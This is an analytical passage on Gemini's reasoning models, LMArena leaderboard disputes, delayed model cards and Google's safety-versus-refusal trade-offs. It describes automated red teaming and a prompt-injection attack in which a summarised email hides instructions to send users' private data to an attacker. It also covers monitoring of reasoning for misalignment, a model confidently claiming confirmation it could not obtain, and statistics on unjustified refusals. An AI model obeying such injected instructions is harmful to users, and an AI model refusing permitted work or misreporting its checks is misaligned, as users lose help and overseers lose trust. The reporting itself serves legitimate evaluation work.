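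The team did not name its reinforcement learning algorithm or publish the amount of compute, the training problems or the proportions of the different rewards. It also did not say whether it rewarded or penalized the thinking itself, for example for its length. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training.

### Thinking budgets

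Flash Thinking was a separate experimental model, but with Gemini 2.5, Google made thinking part of its main models, for images, audio and long documents as well as text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) calls the model the company's first "fully hybrid" reasoning model because developers can turn its thinking on or off. They can also set a thinking budget, which limits the tokens it may use for reasoning. Google later added budgets to 2.5 Pro. Without a budget, the amount of thinking varies with the complexity of the task, according to Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5*.

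The Gemini Team varied the thinking budget on three benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and found that larger budgets gave significantly higher accuracy. Rae showed a similar trend across successive Gemini models, with compute on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, each equal gain requires more compute than the last. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds four points, the next four points take another 2,000 tokens and the four after that another 4,000. Rae's comparison mixes the effect of thinking with that of better models.

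The next table, which compares Gemini 2.0 Flash without thinking to the two main 2.5 models with thinking, has the same problem, but the pattern is still informative.

| Test | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 29.7% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.3% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, keeping to a document | 84.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
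| SimpleQA, recalling facts | 29.9% | 26.9% | 54.0% |

Between the two Flash models, scores for mathematics and programming more than doubled, while recall of facts fell slightly. The Pro model recalled far more facts. One would expect this if thinking helps a model work out an answer but cannot supply a fact it never learned.

More thinking can make factual answers worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give the amount of a bail bond, or say "I don't know" if it was unsure. With a budget of 256 tokens, its reasoning broke off early and it declined to answer. With a larger budget, it reasoned that it was "getting confirmation", though it had no search tool to confirm anything, and confidently gave a wrong amount.

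### Deep Think and the contests of 2025

A longer chain of reasoning helps little if it starts from a bad idea. Deep Think, which Google announced in May 2025, pursues several lines of reasoning at once. Rae described it as a mode built on 2.5 Pro, with a very high thinking budget and parallel chains that can draw on one another. Reranking, by contrast, can only pick one of the finished candidates. On an algebra problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think began with a proof by contradiction, explored two theorems and combined them in a correct proof.

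Parallel reasoning multiplies the computation needed for an answer but adds much less to the delay. At 100 tokens a second, eight chains of 20,000 tokens each would take about 27 minutes to generate in sequence, but a little over three minutes in parallel, plus the time needed to combine them.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and the contest's graders marked them. In September, at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five-hour limit, which would have put it in second place.

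The Deep Think that Google released to subscribers on 1 August was a faster version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares it with other models of the time, all working without tools:

| Test | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Deep Think | OpenAI o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% (bronze) | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
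| LiveCodeBench v6 | 74.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 79.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 21.6% | 34.8% | 20.3% | 25.4% |

The table understates Deep Think's lead on the olympiad problems, because its score comes from single attempts while the other models' scores come from the best of 32. Parallel reasoning was one of several changes from 2.5 Pro. Google had also trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques on theorem-proving data, and had given it a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

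Deep Think's extra ability extended beyond mathematics. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on the model and found that its technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reached the early-warning level set by Google's rules. Google DeepMind added safeguards before the release while it studied the question further.

### Thinking in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

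By November 2025, Deep Think was an optional setting of the main model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google had also trained Gemini 3 Pro itself with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and multi-step problems, a kind of training it had added for Deep Think in the previous generation.

Deep Think did not help with everything. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking skills in February 2026 and found that, accounting for the extra computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think showed no sign of greater skill. It did do well on machine learning research. In one task, it cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

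Google DeepMind published scores for Gemini 4 and its rivals. On RiemannBench, a mathematics test, Argon scored 76.0 percent, Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 72.0, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.6. On FrontierSWE 2, a programming test, GPT-6 Astra led with 65.5 percent and Carbon scored 61.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third on its general index in November, with 61 points, behind the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

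### Delay, cost and search

Thinking makes a dialogue agent slower and more expensive. Neon generates about 110 tokens a second and costs $15 per million output tokens. A 100-token reply takes about one second and costs 0.15 cents. If the model first generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits a minute and a half and the reply costs 15 cents.

Google has since offered a choice of "thinking levels", which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes as a way to control quality, cost and delay. Neon has four of them, as Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. Artificial Analysis measured what the levels buy on its demanding test tasks:

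| Model and level | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, high | 60 | $7.76 | about 36 minutes |
| Neon, high | about 60 | less than half of Carbon's | – |
| Neon, extra high | 61 | $6.44 | about 21 minutes |

Moving Neon from high to extra high therefore adds about one point and raises the cost by at least 66 percent. On one of the tests, GDP.pdf, the score was lower at extra high, 28.0 percent compared with 33.4 percent at high. Rae had acknowledged in 2025 that Gemini models sometimes overthink. A lower level is probably better for most conversations, and the highest makes sense only when a slightly better answer is worth a long wait.

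Gemini 2.5 can search while it reasons, read the results and send a more specific query, whereas LaMDA wrote a draft and then looked up its claims. Searching can supply facts that the model fails to recall even with more thinking. Google's Deep Research agent, which browses the web at length before writing a report, scored 7.95 percent on Humanity's Last Exam in December 2024. By June 2025, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 26.9 percent, or 32.4 percent with more computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6 percent without tools.

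### Who gets to read the reasoning

Thinking also produces a second text, which may contain things that the answer leaves out. A model asked about a poison could list dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse to give them in its answer. *Gemini 2.5* reports that in Google's tests, the 2.5 models broke content policies slightly more often when the thinking was visible. The Gemini Team gave no figures or explanation, but some of the difference may be because there was more text to judge.

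Flash Thinking showed its full reasoning. The first version of 2.5 Pro hid its reasoning tokens and showed a more general account instead, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google added thought summaries to its developer services in May 2025, VentureBeat reported.

Developers who had relied on the full text objected that they could no longer see where a faulty answer came from. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly rejects a refund. The full reasoning might show that it counted the 30-day limit from the order instead of the delivery, which the developer could fix with one sentence in the instructions. From a summary, the developer might learn only that the model checked the refund policy. Researchers have the same difficulty, since the explanation of why Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the bail question is based on summaries of its thinking.

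Summaries are quicker to read than Gemini's full reasoning, and they make it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning. They also give customers less evidence than Google has about how its models behave. Google DeepMind monitors Argon's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with its developers' intentions, and stops the model when necessary.

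This monitoring works only if the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list norms for chain of thought among the highlights of their safety team's work at Google DeepMind. They believe the team helped move the field away from dismissing such reasoning as "often unfaithful". Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning cannot test whether it is faithful.

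## Comparing models by public votes on LMArena

Developers often cite LMArena, a free public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, as evidence of which chatbots people prefer. Tests with known answers, such as mathematics problems, do not measure this. The research organisation LMSYS first ran the site under the name Chatbot Arena, and its operators now call it Arena. Voters on LMArena apply whatever standard they like, whereas the paid raters who scored Meena and LaMDA followed written definitions of a good reply. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site's method, lists Google and its subsidiary Kaggle among the project's supporters, along with other companies such as Microsoft.

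### From votes to ratings

A visitor to LMArena types a request and receives replies from two unnamed models, A and B. The visitor can send further messages before voting for A, for B, for a tie or against both models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter.

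Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead gives each model a rating $R$ and adjusts all the ratings together until they predict the votes as well as possible. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which Gemini's reward model applied to single replies:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings predict a 50 percent win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent. The formula can compare two models that were never paired in a vote by using their results against common opponents.

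*Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena. That gap implies that voters would prefer the newer model about 67 percent of the time ($1/(1 + 10^{-122/400}) \approx 0.67$). The Gemini Team links the gain to better post-training, but pre-training had changed too.

Between the same two models, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 17.5 to 88 percent. The votes probably shifted less because both models can handle most everyday requests. On LMArena's separate ranking for building web applications, 2.5 Pro gained more than 500 points, which implies a win rate of about 95 percent.

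### Google's experimental models

In November 2024 Google began releasing experimental Gemini models in quick succession, each named after its release date. Gemini-Exp-1114 scored 1344, up from 1301 for the previous Gemini model, according to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*. The 43-point gain corresponds to a 56 percent win rate against the previous model, and the new score tied OpenAI's GPT-4o for first place. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reports that the model won 62 percent of its battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

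OpenAI retook the lead with a new version of GPT-4o on 20 November. A day later Google released Gemini-Exp-1121, and Willison's *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* recorded that it then held the top spot. LMArena's announcement, reproduced by Analytics India Magazine, reported a tie for first place and a 20-point improvement. A model with a 20-point lead wins 53 battles in 100, so most users would not notice the difference. Arena now reports a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the range of positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in the votes.

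Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental topped the ranking after its launch in late March 2025. Google has also tested models on the site under codenames. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared as "Nano-Banana", a name LMArena later confirmed.

Gemini-Exp-1114 ranked first overall and led in mathematics and creative writing, but came third in programming. A Beebom reviewer found that it stumbled in his own tests, described in *Google's Experimental Gemini Model Tops the Leaderboard, But Stumbles in My Tests*. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considered Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower. These are individual impressions, and one expert's requests may differ a lot from those of thousands of voters.

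### Separating style from content

Voters may also prefer a reply because it is longer or better laid out. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two replies to the prediction:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

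Here $\beta$ is a model's rating in units of about 174 LMArena points. Each $z_k$ measures a difference in length, headings, bold text or lists, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

The calculation estimates the ratings and the style effects from the same votes. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimated effect of length is 0.5. A model whose replies are three times as long as its opponent's has a $z$ of 0.5 and gains 0.25 units, or 43 points. Without style control, those points would count toward the model's quality.

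Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting had a much smaller effect. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Gemini-Exp-1114 fell from joint first to fourth, while Gemini-Exp-1121 placed second. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

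Style control can also overcorrect. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, so the formula may attribute some of the effect of quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Gemini-Exp-1114's fall therefore shows that its style helped its rank, but not that Google chose the style to win votes.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

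In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules favoured large companies. They analysed two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Most of Google's were Gemini models, and one was a Gemma 3 model. The count leaves out LMArena's specialised rankings, so the true totals may be higher.

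Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good, because the winner is partly the luckiest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it. The size of the gain thus depends heavily on how far the scores spread:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Expected gain, best of 10 | Expected gain, best of 20 |
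|---|---|---|
| 6.3 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 27 points | 42 points | 50 points |
| 65 points | 100 points | 121 points |

The first row is roughly the spread that chance alone produces after 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, since more variants should give a larger gain.

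In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what chance alone would give, and said the boost disappears as new votes come in.

However, the scores of versions that actually differ vary by more than chance. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models placed between them. They also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from chance differences.

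New votes after release remove that luck but not a real difference in appeal. A variant that Google picked because LMArena's voters liked it would keep its advantage, whether or not it was better at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models.

### Who gets the data

Developers who serve their own models on LMArena also receive the requests visitors send them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. A single Google model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

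LMArena also disputed the paper's figure for open models, saying their share was 40.9 percent rather than 8.8. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings it to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues measured the value of such data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena. GPT-4o judged each reply against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

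| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while exam scores fell slightly. Repeated requests may explain part of the gain, since 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. LMArena's users also have particular interests, and one sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

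LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much from human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation was measured across different models and might weaken for models trained specifically on LMArena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on the data helps with similar requests, but it only weakly indicates how much public ratings would change.

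### Did Google train for votes?

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on LMArena that differed from the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the site.

The evidence about Google is circumstantial. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that a company could top the ranking twice within a week, as Google did in November 2024, without testing several variants at once. But testing variants is ordinary product development, and access to voters' requests does not prove that Google trained on them. RLHF trains a model to please raters, so it should raise the model's LMArena score even if nobody at Google is trying to.

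Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved on HiddenMath-Hard, a private Google test that does not rely on votes. It scored 80.5 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of its 122-point gain on LMArena may still come from style rather than ability, and the published figures do not separate the two.

### How the rules have changed

LMArena adopted some of the critics' proposals. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has given less weight since July 2025 to battles between models that appear often. In September 2025 it began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. It now also keeps a public list of retired models.

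Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several private variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena also shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models.

Arena has had to correct other biases in the votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles, and found that these voters favoured the reply on the left. It has since added rankings that rely less on votes, such as the Alignment Index of October 2026, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions in real sessions with AI agents.

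### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Gemini 2.5 Pro topped LMArena in spring 2025, anyone could use it free, within limits, in the Gemini app, but Google had not yet published a model card for it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a broken promise. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all major public models more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

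A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that its documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether British or American government institutes had evaluated it.

Google labelled the model "Experimental", which might justify a delay if only a few testers had access but is a poor excuse when the model is in a public app. Google also advertised that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", which would bring it within the White House commitment. The full technical report, which includes safety results, uses LMArena scores from 16 June, nearly three months after the launch.

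Google was faster with Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card dates from November 2025, the month the model joined LMArena. Gemini 4 Argon was ranked before its safety documentation came out. Arena listed the model on 30 September 2026, under a rule that allows models to appear up to two weeks before public release. Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, and on the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, also from October, has sections on independent external testing.

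The three later Gemini 4 models were still missing from Google DeepMind's public list of model cards on 23 November, almost two weeks after Carbon became generally available. Google may have documented them elsewhere.

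## Balancing refusals against helpfulness in Gemini 2.5

The safety results in Google's model cards concern two opposite mistakes a dialogue agent can make, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Reducing one often increases the other, because the agent can rarely tell from a request why someone is making it. A parent trying to keep a child safe and a poisoner could both ask, in the same words, which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

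Suppose a model estimates the risk of each request and refuses those above a boundary. A developer tests three versions on 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict boundary | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) |
| Looser boundary | 12 (12%) | 27 (3%) |
| Better estimates of risk | 5 (5%) | 27 (3%) |

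Loosening the boundary avoids 63 needless refusals but produces 7 more harmful answers. The trade is worthwhile if a harmful answer is less than nine times as bad as a needless refusal. To reduce one error without increasing the other, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as in the last row.

An agent can often reply well without either fully complying or refusing. For example, it can name dangerous cleaning products and explain what to do after an accident without describing how to make a toxic gas on purpose. Google said it wanted Gemini 2.5 to refuse only when no response could meet the user's goal without breaking a content policy. When Gemini had to refuse, it was supposed to do so respectfully and without assuming bad intentions.

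### From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5

In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team writes that its 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. It therefore trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. The table shows how each model's scores differ from those of a Gemini 1.5 model. A minus sign means an improvement for violations and a decline for instruction following.

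| Model | Compared with | English text violations | Violations in other languages | Image violations | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.5 Flash | −14.3% | −7.3% | +4.6% | −19.7% |
| 2.0 Flash | 1.5 Flash | −12.7% | −7.8% | +5.2% | −13.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | −8.2% | +1.1% | +6.4% | +13.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | 1.5 Pro | −0.9% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +14.8% |

Gemini 2.0 broke the policies less often in text but became much less helpful. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a third of that improvement in English but followed instructions far better. "Substantially safer" describes only the text results, since all four models had more violations than their predecessors when a request included an image. The team reports that none of the increases involved egregious content.

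### A reward from raters and a critic

During supervised fine-tuning, when a model broke a policy or refused when it could have given a safe and helpful answer, the team revised the response with human help and a method loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined grades from the Critic, which applies written rubrics, and scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons.

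Sparrow's reward had similarly combined raters' preferences with scores for following written rules. For Gemini, suppose the Critic scores a response to the cleaning products request, giving one point for staying within policy and one for helping the user. The scores below are invented, and the total is a simple sum because Google has not published its formula.

| Response | Preference score | Within policy | Helpful | Total |
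|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and warns against misuse | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Names the products and gives first-aid advice | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Also explains how to produce the gas | 1.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |

If responses were scored on preferences alone, the last one would win because raters like its detail. A rubric that covered only policy would give the refusal as many points as the useful answer. Including helpfulness in the rubric discourages the model from refusing everything that looks risky.

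### The regressions in 2.5 Flash

Google's model card compared 2.5 Flash with a different predecessor, 2.0 Flash, and the result looked worse. All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns* reported that the new model had regressed by 4.1 percent on text safety and 9.6 percent on image safety. The June update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) confirms both figures for the April preview and adds results for the general release.

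| Change from 2.0 Flash | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.1% | +8.7% |
| Violations across several languages | −0.49% | +1.55% |
| Image violations | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1% | +12.7% |
| Instruction following | +30.1% | +33.5% |

The version Google released for general use was therefore less safe by these measures than the preview that had drawn the criticism. Its increase in text violations was more than twice the preview's.

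These changes are in percentage points, and Google did not publish 2.0 Flash's rate, so readers cannot tell how large the relative increase was. If 2.0 Flash broke the policies on 5 percent of the test requests, the preview broke them on 9.1 percent, nearly twice as often. If 2.0 Flash broke them on 40 percent, the preview broke them on 44.1 percent, only about a tenth more often.

Google said that some of the flagged replies were false positives, harmless text that the automated test had marked as a violation. It said the rest came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. If a novelist asks for a speech by a 1930s demagogue, a cautious model refuses, while a more obedient one writes a convincing speech, which the test may flag as hateful. Whether the second model has made a mistake depends on what the policy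 allows in fiction.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors harm from AI, classed the case described in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) as a hazard, because the model could plausibly cause harm but nobody had reported any.

### Two baselines that do not connect

It is tempting to combine the model card with the technical report to trace Flash from version 1.5 to 2.5, but the figures do not fit together. Subtracting the 2.0 Flash results from the 2.5 Flash results in the report gives these differences:

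| Change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | Implied by the report | Model card, general release |
|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| Violations in other or several languages | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Instruction following | +26.8 | +33.5 |

Google warns in both documents that it has updated its tests and that the results are not comparable with those in earlier cards. Changing the test requests can affect two models' violation rates differently. If Google added more requests for dark fiction, the rate would rise for a model that writes such fiction and stay the same for one that refuses.

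Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, reports that text violations fell by 8.6 points and image violations by 2.8 compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The later technical report, using the same baseline, reports that text violations fell by only 0.9 points and image violations rose by 1.8. The final version may have been less strict than the May preview, or the new tests may have caught more violations, but the published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

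The choice of baseline also affects how a release looks. The May preview of 2.5 Pro improved on every safety measure compared with 1.5 Pro, while Google compared 2.5 Flash with the stricter 2.0 Flash. Google had a reasonable excuse for the difference, since it had released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. But the Pro model card doesn't show whether 2.5 Pro was also less strict than the generation just before it.

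In both sets of Flash results, 2.5 Flash followed instructions much better than 2.0 Flash and broke the policies more often. This is good evidence that there is a trade-off, but not of how large it is.

### Gemini models as attackers

The Gemini Team also used automated red teaming to find failures, with language models doing the adversarial testing that people had done for Sparrow. Some Gemini models write requests meant to make the target model fail, starting from material such as policy guidelines, topics in the news and past complaints. Other Gemini models score the replies, and the attacking models use those scores to improve their next attempts. The attacking models have no access to the target's parameters and write in ordinary language, as a user would.

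The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, and the team uses them to build new tests and training data. It looks for unhelpful replies as well as dangerous ones:

| Model | Unhelpful replies | Dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

The violation rate of about a quarter comes from attackers looking for weaknesses, so it does not show how often ordinary users receive dangerous answers. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, dangerous replies rose by 1.7 points and unhelpful ones fell by 1.5, which fits the trade-off in the model card. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than 2.0 Flash on both, so a more capable model may reduce both errors. But the differences are small, and the team gives no margins of error.

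Gemini models act as attackers, target and judges, so they may share blind spots, and the judges will not count a harmful reply that they fail to recognise. The table also covers only dangerous content, such as instructions for causing injury. Google traced most of the genuine violations by 2.5 Flash to sexual and hateful content, so the table can't show whether those violations were minor.

In another set of automated attacks, the harmful request came from a third party. The user asked Gemini to summarise an email, which contained hidden instructions to send the user's private information to an attacker. Gemini can refuse those instructions without being less helpful to the user, who never gave them. The most effective attack on 2.0 Flash, which used scenarios such as role-play, obtained the information in 98.4 percent of cases, compared with 53.6 percent for 2.5 Flash and 30.8 percent for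 2.5 Pro. The team attributes the improvement to training on such attacks. Another method, which added random tokens to the instructions, still succeeded 63.8 percent of the time against 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.2 percent against 2.5 Flash.

### Who decided that the losses were "not egregious"?

Google defends 2.5 Flash by citing a manual review of the flagged replies, in which it says the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. It does not define "egregious", identify the reviewers or say how many replies they read. Because Google groups the two categories together, its statement could be true whether 10 percent or 90 percent of the flagged replies were false positives.

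False positives can explain an increase only if the test produces more of them with the new model. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of replies from both models, the errors cancel out when Google subtracts one rate from the other. A higher false-positive rate for the new model is plausible here, because a model that refuses fewer requests for dark fiction produces more text that resembles a violation. But Google did not publish separate false-positive rates for the two models. Reviewing flagged replies also cannot reveal violations that the test missed.

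Google's assurance evaluations are better evidence for its defence. As with Gemini 1.0, a group outside the development team ran them, using requests it kept secret. The group found that 2.5 Flash had similar content safety to 2.0 Flash, including on child safety. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model. The testers were not independent of Google, which published their conclusion without the figures.

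These evaluations also showed that refusals were uneven. A model should decline to guess when asked something about a person that a photograph cannot show. The 2.0 and 2.5 models guessed less often than Gemini 1.5. However, they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin, a difference that an average refusal rate would not show.

Outsiders can send their own requests to Gemini, but they cannot repeat Google's tests without the original requests, grading instructions and flagged replies. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert made a similar complaint about the first model card for 2.5 Pro, calling its information on safety evaluations "meager".

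Outside researchers have also found that Gemini 2.5 could still be too cautious. *Dual Standards*, a 2026 paper summarised by Lantern, tried to use 2.5 Flash to judge which replies from other chatbots were more heavily moderated. Gemini's API blocked every attempt on safety grounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the task. A separate filter may have blocked the requests, so the case does not necessarily reveal a fault in the model's training.

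Google's explanation is plausible, and its separate internal tests support it. But the public evidence shows only that automated tests flagged more replies, not how many of those replies a reasonable person would consider harmful.

### The trade-off in later models

By Gemini 3, Google had replaced the instruction-following measure in its model cards with a measure of unjustified refusals. The new measure is easier to interpret because a model can get better at following instructions, for example by keeping to a word limit, without refusing less often. In the next table, changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means an improvement in every column.

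| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
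| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

With Gemini 3 Pro, the balance moved back towards caution. Google DeepMind reported far fewer text violations than for 2.5 Pro but more unjustified refusals, the reverse of the change with 2.5 Flash. Google said the model kept unjustified refusals "low" but gave no rate, so readers cannot tell whether the 3.7-point increase was, for example, from 2 to 5.7 percent or from 20 to 23.7 percent.

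Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports the best results in the table. Text violations, image violations and unjustified refusals all fell, and only the multilingual score worsened, by a tenth of a point. Changing how strict the model was could not have reduced both violations and unjustified refusals, so the model probably became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Google then changed very little with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

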